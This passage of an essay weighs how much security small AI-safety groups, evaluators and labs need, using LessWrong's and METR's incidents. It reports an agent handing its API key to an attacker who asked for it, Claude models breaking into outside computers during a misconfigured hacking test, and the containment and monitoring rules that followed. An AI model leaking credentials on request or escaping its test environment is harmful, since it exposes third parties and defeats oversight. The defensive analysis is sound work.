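| Test | What LessWrong did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | RobertM wrote the statement. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, broadly endorsed the part about LessWrong's security. | Met |
| Scope | Listed 21 kinds of data and admitted there were probably more. | Mostly met |
| End date | None. | Not met |
| Review triggers | A cheaper audit, with no price named. Leaks of private messages elsewhere, agreed informally in a comment. | Partly met |
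| Baseline protections | An AI search for flaws in its own code. The rest is mostly unknown. | Unclear |
| Third-party loss | Considered what might happen to users, but dismissed most deletion requests. | Partly met |
| Notice | Public and specific, with advice that users can follow. | Met for active readers |

LessWrong does better on ownership and notice than most organizations of its size. Few of them would publish a list of everything a thief could take. The team had also told users years earlier, in answer to their questions, that private messages were there to make pseudonymous authors reachable and that nobody should use them for serious secrets.

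The missing end date matters more after the Zero Energy result than it did in April. RobertM himself expected the danger to grow. A statement written the day after the Mythos announcement deserves another look eight months later, even if the team reaches the same decision.

Some of LessWrong's weakness also looks like neglect. When a commenter asked about offline backups, a team member doubted that any existed for private content, but was sure that some old copies of the database were in "some random cloud drives somewhere" or on an old laptop. Keeping these copies doesn't seem to help the team work faster. They hold other people's messages, the team doesn't know exactly where they are, and a thief who found one wouldn't need to break into LessWrong. The cloud key that leaked in 2024 was also old. Finding and destroying stray copies and keys would probably take a day or two.

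RobertM's warning lets people change what they write from now on and replace a password they once sent in a message. It does little for somebody who wrote about their health or employer in 2019 and can't remove what they wrote without asking the team for a favor.

### A weak site and an old archive

Running a weakly defended website and keeping years of private messages on it are separate decisions, but RobertM defends them together. The first decision is sound. LessWrong's public posts exist in many copies, on the Internet Archive and elsewhere, so an intruder who defaced or deleted them would cause a brief disruption and some repair work. The team can notice such an attack and fix the flaw afterwards. If the team spent months hardening the site instead of improving it, users would probably lose more than they gained.

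Keeping the old messages is much harder to defend. A leak would mostly harm users and the people they wrote about, and repairing the site wouldn't undo it. The team's best argument about how much work deletion would take applies to a far larger project than the one Gwern proposed. The remaining reason to keep the messages is that some users want to find their old conversations where they left them, which is a real benefit, but nobody has measured how many people want it.

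The team could ask users whether they want to keep their old messages on the site. It could email everyone a copy of their messages, then delete conversations older than a year or two unless both participants chose to keep them there. People who value the archive would lose little, and those who have forgotten what they wrote would no longer depend on LessWrong's security to keep it private.

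## Does the answer change for groups that work on AI safety?

LessWrong defended its weak security with reasons that an early-stage startup might give. Groups that work on AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from AI systems, can also argue that they have little time. If powerful AI is only a year or two away, research that arrives late may be useless, so spending a month on server security would hurt their work more than it would hurt a software company's. But some of these groups hold information or access that governments and criminals want, and both become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful.

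### How far urgency justifies weak security

Suppose that the nonprofit works on AI safety, that its work will matter for only one more year, and that a breach would end the work for good. As before, the staff can spend four weeks separating their systems, which cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. A breach at a random time in the year would lose the nonprofit 26 weeks of work on average, so lowering the chance by five percentage points saves about 1.3 weeks, and the four-week project isn't worth doing. If the work will matter for three years, the project saves about 11 weeks and is worth doing.

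A short deadline can therefore justify turning down a month-long security project even when a breach would be fatal, but it doesn't justify skipping a half-day measure that lowers the risk by a comparable amount.

However, people who think powerful AI is close should also expect more attacks. The AI evaluator METR thinks confidential information about models and AI companies is becoming more valuable. In its job advertisement *Chief Information Security Officer*, METR says it expects "increasingly heavy pressure from external actors and internal agents". If the nonprofit's yearly chance of a breach were 40% and the same project halved it, the project would save five to six weeks even with only a year left. A group that cites short timelines as the reason it can't spare the month should also use them when it estimates its chance of being attacked.

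A short deadline also doesn't reduce the harm that a breach does to other people.

Another argument for accepting more risk is that much AI safety work is meant to be public. Someone who steals a paper a week before publication only gets to read it a week early. This is a good reason not to spend much on keeping drafts secret, but it doesn't apply to a group's correspondence, or to the possibility that somebody changes its results before regulators read them.

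AI safety groups are also often small. METR advertises a salary of $402,048 to $578,583 a year for a security chief, and a ten-person nonprofit could probably hire several researchers for that. Such a nonprofit can't match METR's security, but it can avoid taking on the kind of secrets that require it.

### Attackers who don't need to make money

Having little that a thief could sell doesn't protect a group from a government that wants to know what it knows.

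Greig (2026) reports in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* that hackers began emailing AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms in July 2026. The security company Proofpoint links the hackers to China. The first emails appeared to come from Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and later ones from Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a foreign policy expert. They invited recipients to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls, neither of which existed. The hackers sent a link only after the recipient replied, and it led to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

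DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* that the hackers also posed as an Anthropic employee. Jones (2026) reports in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* that they wanted to learn about American AI strategy and regulation. They could do that without selling anything.

The known campaigns were small. Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) reports that Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organizations. Proofpoint wouldn't name the targets, but Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a university research center. Beijing has long denied cyberespionage. Two years earlier, Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that a Chinese-speaking group had sent malware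 to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organization.

These counts are probably far too low to use as a base rate, since a security company can count only the attempts it sees. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, argues that most state attacks are never made public. He points out that most targets in leaked US National Security Agency records don't appear in any public disclosure (Ladish (2024), *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). There seems to be no public count of how often states target AI safety groups or how often they succeed.

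Campaign groups in other fields offer a rough comparison. Since April 2025, hackers linked to the Chinese government have sent phishing emails to Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists abroad and impersonated people the activists might trust, according to Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales*. Private contractors carry out some of this work, so a state can attack small groups without using its best hackers. But these activists work on subjects that Beijing considers central, and it may be much less interested in a group lobbying for AI regulation in Washington or Brussels.

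A group's chance of being targeted hardly affects whether it should adopt protections that take little effort. A ten-person policy group should adopt passkeys, which defeat fake login pages, whether that chance is 1% or 30% a year. It would need a better estimate before spending a month on a more ambitious protection.

### What an outside evaluator holds

AI companies give evaluators access that nobody else outside the company has. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March.

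Companies do this because they can't show the public everything: some information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. The evaluator sees the evidence and publishes its conclusions. If the evaluator leaked the evidence, companies would have a good reason to stop sharing it, and the public would lose the evaluator's judgment too.

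METR sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Results and transcripts that METR has put online | None listed |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or ones that include a model's hidden reasoning | Keys to private models, to hidden reasoning, or to models without their usual safeguards |
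| 4. Highly sensitive information | How companies design and train models, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

METR keeps the last two categories behind strict barriers and tries not to slow down researchers who work only with the first two. As it would at any other organization, this means accepting more risk for the less sensitive work in return for speed.

On the strict side, METR (2026) described its controls in February 2026, a month before the first attack. They include most of the baseline protections a small team should have and many more. Staff can log in only with phishing-resistant methods, and METR's computers run only approved software. Only the researchers evaluating a private model can see its output, and everybody refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New employees practice answering awkward questions about confidential work. METR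 also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as betting on a public prediction market using inside knowledge of an AI company.

METR also had outside assurance. Its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers whether its security controls were well designed on August 1, 2025. Like any Type 1 audit, it did not test whether the controls worked over the following months. The audit covered the platform on which METR runs evaluations, whereas the March theft happened on a researcher's personal server.

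### The key stolen in March

In March 2026, a METR researcher who had no access to the two sensitive categories was running AI agents on a server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The AI-written application had a flaw that silently turned off the login, so the server was open to anyone for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents, hoping to find carelessly built sites with keys on them. The attacker asked one of the agents on the server for its API key, a kind of password that lets a program use a company's AI models, and the agent revealed it. They also set up their own way to log back in to the server, then used METR's account for three weeks. They used models that anybody can buy, but the use would have cost about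 $600,000.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its staff regularly run huge evaluations and are used to strange, often spurious, error messages about usage limits. Not everyone could see on the internal dashboard when the account was hitting those limits. METR also wasn't paying for the tokens, so spending had no natural limit, and keys of this kind had no setting to cap it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the $600,000 is the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss, because the model's developer had given them to METR for free. The developer bore the actual cost of the computing, so this was a third-party loss. An organization that pays for its usage will eventually see an alarming bill, but free credits removed that warning while protecting METR from the loss.

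Once METR realized that the extra usage wasn't part of an evaluation, it traced the usage to the server and cut off the researcher's access. It preserved a copy of the server as evidence, replaced the credentials on it, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the AI company. METR's security consultant, Calif, confirmed that the attacker had taken only the one key. METR then clarified its rules about putting its credentials on outside devices, began reviewing applications before researchers make them public, added spending alerts where possible, and worked on removing false alarms.

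### The probing in May and the misfiled data

In early May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to the newest AI models. METR watched them use AI agents to look for flaws in everything it had on the internet. They also tried stolen passwords on its login services, scanned each new service as it appeared, and sent phishing emails to staff. METR switched off almost all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data until it understood the attack.

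Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through the public website where it displays transcripts. Visitors were supposed to see only published data, but a bug let queries reach unpublished evaluation data too. That database should have held only results from public models, which belong in the second category, but somebody had mistakenly included outputs from sensitive models, which belong in the third.

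An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it privately, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward. METR had also taken the service down during its earlier shutdown, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An organization with a database like METR's has to read such reports, even the ones that LessWrong would probably leave unanswered because it can't easily check them.

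The hackers had tried the exposed service in passing before METR knew about them, and they didn't return to it. METR thinks it highly unlikely that they got anything, because they would have had to find the bug, identify the sensitive transcripts and download them without triggering an error message. That inference is reasonable, but METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, which suggests that its records from May were less complete than it would like.

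METR now runs its public applications on systems separated from its internal ones, so that a mistake in a public service can't expose internal data. It has also hired a security lead, plans to hire a full-time security engineer, asked Calif to attack its systems as a test, shut down old infrastructure it didn't need, and made its credentials expire sooner.

### Where the boundary held

METR's lighter rules for public models probably made the March theft easier, but keeping private models separate limited the damage. An intruder with complete control of the researcher's server got a key to models that anybody can buy. If every researcher had held keys to private models, the same flaw could have given a criminal a model with its safeguards removed. Applying the strictest rules to all of METR's work would have made the theft less likely, but it would have slowed down all the researchers who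 don't handle secrets.

The boundary failed in May, when some of a private model's outputs were in a database that METR protected less, and limits on who could open that model's outputs didn't protect them there. Sorting data by sensitivity saves a team a lot of effort, but people will sometimes put things in the wrong place. The sorting is also getting harder. METR describes its four categories as simplified and sees increasingly important differences within them, such as when a company supplies a public model with special settings. A transcript's category may also change when a private model goes on sale.

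Small groups can copy the idea with little effort by using two categories instead of four. They should treat unlabeled data as sensitive until somebody has checked it, and regularly search the less protected storage for sensitive data. METR's codenames would help with this search, since a program could look for a codename such as "playful-panda" in a database that is supposed to contain only public models.

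METR deliberately chose looser security for its public-model research, but some of its other weaknesses weren't deliberate. In September it advertised for a security chief to take over areas now spread across teams and to fill gaps "that currently have no owner". Nobody can knowingly accept a risk in an area that nobody is responsible for, so even an organization with an audit, a consultant and a detailed policy can neglect parts of its security without deciding to.

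### What AI companies require of evaluators

An outside evaluator can't choose its level of security alone, because AI companies set conditions for access to their models. In a 2025 report, Anthropic described checking users' security practices before giving them models without some of the usual filters.

The conditions became much more specific after an accident that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026. In three incidents, Claude models had broken into real computers while an outside company was testing their hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were meant to be cut off from the internet, but somebody had misconfigured the tester's systems. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names the tester as Irregular, which also assessed GPT-6 Astra. The harm fell on the computers' owners, who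 had no connection with the test. Weak security at an evaluator can therefore let a dangerous model out, in addition to the more commonly discussed risk of letting attackers in.

Anthropic paused all outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and had resumed them by August 31. Every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices:

- The test runs in a sealed environment, without internet access by default, and the tester checks the seal before every evaluation.
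- Before testing starts, the tester has the model try to escape, under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that each challenge is solvable, because a model stuck on an impossible task tends to look for other ways around it.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed, and a monitor ends the run if the model goes beyond them.
- Keys to the model stay outside the environment where it works.

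The last rule would probably have prevented the theft at METR, since an agent can't reveal a key it can't read. But the rules wouldn't have applied there, because the researcher was using public models.

A small evaluator might need weeks to set all this up, and unlike most small teams, it can't reasonably decide that the time is better spent elsewhere. One evaluator's mistake also affects the others, as when Anthropic's pause covered testers who had done nothing wrong.

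The claim that one leak can end an evaluator's access is still mostly a prediction. METR had a key stolen in March and exposed sensitive data in May, but in October Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. METR had reported the theft to the company concerned, investigated it with outside help and published an account. As far as it knows, it lost nothing from the two sensitive categories. There is no public case of a company's training methods being stolen from an evaluator, so nobody knows how a company would react.

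Secrecy also has a drawback, because the more an evaluator has to protect, the more say companies will want over what it publishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a lighter review in October and to redact any part of it. It also reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers have to trust that a company with a veto would also let a harsh review through. METR showed its account of the two security incidents to several AI companies before publishing it, and made minor wording changes in response.

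If evaluators work inside an AI company and the evidence stays on its systems, they have less to lose from a break-in at their own offices. But an evaluator's stolen login could then give access to nearly as much as an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

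### Why a company that holds model weights can't reason like a startup

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. METR doesn't list weights in any of its four categories, but the companies that develop the leading models hold them, and some of these companies describe themselves as devoted to safety.

A startup can discount a future breach because it may have closed by then. That reasoning doesn't work for model weights, since a stolen copy would still exist after the company closed. Waiting for an attack before fixing a hole also fails, as it does for private messages, because the fix doesn't undo the theft. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Ladish reports that his research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model, for a few hundred dollars.

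The attackers are different too. Ladish's talk uses a scale of five security levels. Level 2 protects against opportunistic criminals, and Level 3 against skilled groups without government backing, such as Lapsus$, which broke into the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. Level 4 should stop moderate efforts by states. Level 5 is meant to protect against a top state that badly wants what the company has, and Ladish thinks leading AI companies need Level 5. In February 2024 he guessed that most were between Levels 2 and 3.

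Ladish cited a RAND estimate that the research needed for Level 5 might take five years, and guessed that it might cost a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent this much would fall behind competitors that didn't, so one that counts only its own losses will stop well short of Level 5. Ladish concluded that governments will probably have to be involved.

His guess about the companies is almost three years old, and at least one company has since changed its priorities. In April 2026 Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their normal work, and most had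 done so by early summer. The company also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

This is Anthropic's own account, and it leaves out which attackers the new defenses would stop. Still, Anthropic made the opposite choice from the startup while competing in a very competitive market. Anthropic also admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Ladish describes the same pattern in the theft of F-35 fighter designs, where Chinese hackers targeted less secure contractors and used them to reach other companies. An AI company's defenses therefore depend partly on small evaluators that don't have 150 engineers to reassign.

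One argument for more relaxed protection is that weights lose their value quickly. According to AISI, open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so a thief who stole a year-old model might get little that wasn't already free to download. A company could sensibly guard its old models less carefully than its newest one. The argument doesn't apply to the newest model, because stealing it would give the thief those months of lead.

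People who think powerful AI is close have the most reason to worry about those months. A careful company may plan to use its lead to test a new model slowly, but it loses that lead if a rival or a government steals the weights. Ladish doubts that anyone willing to steal a model would follow the original developer's precautions. So urgency is a reason for a company holding weights to spend more on security.

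### Four kinds of group compared

| Kind of group | What an attacker might want | Who else a breach would harm | Where weak security can be reasonable | Where it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Private messages, drafts, stored keys | Users and people they wrote about | The public website | Old private archives |
| Policy or campaign group | Email, contacts, plans for influencing policy | Officials and others who wrote in confidence | Published research, drafts close to publication | Email and file accounts |
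| Outside evaluator | Unreleased models, companies' secrets | AI companies, and anyone an escaped or stolen model attacks | Work on public models, kept separate | Anything that touches private models or secrets |
| Company holding model weights | The weights, training methods | Potentially everyone | Systems with no path to the weights | Any system that can reach the weights |

A policy group often resembles the forum more than the evaluator. It may publish nearly everything it writes, and a defaced website would disrupt its work only briefly. But its email is sensitive, and the hackers who impersonated White House officials evidently knew this. An official who privately tells the group why a bill is in trouble relies on its security but has no say in it.

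How much security an AI safety group needs depends mostly on what it holds. A three-person team with a key to an unreleased model needs stronger protection for that key than a fifty-person think tank needs for its reports. Working on AI safety doesn't by itself justify accepting more or less risk. A research group that uses only public models and publishes its results can decide much as any other small nonprofit would.

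Few of these groups seem to have published anything like METR's account of its incidents or LessWrong's list of what a thief could take, so it is hard to know how most of them actually decide. These two cases may not be typical, because organizations that publish such accounts have at least thought about the question, and a group that has neglected its security is unlikely to say so publicly.

A group can also become a different kind of target without noticing, by taking on sensitive material. A policy group may agree to read a company's confidential safety plan, or a small research team may accept early access to a model because it would help with a paper. METR wants its security chief to advise on new partnerships and access "before commitments are made". In a smaller group with no security chief, the director can ask what the new material would be worth to somebody else, and turn it down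 if the group can't protect it.
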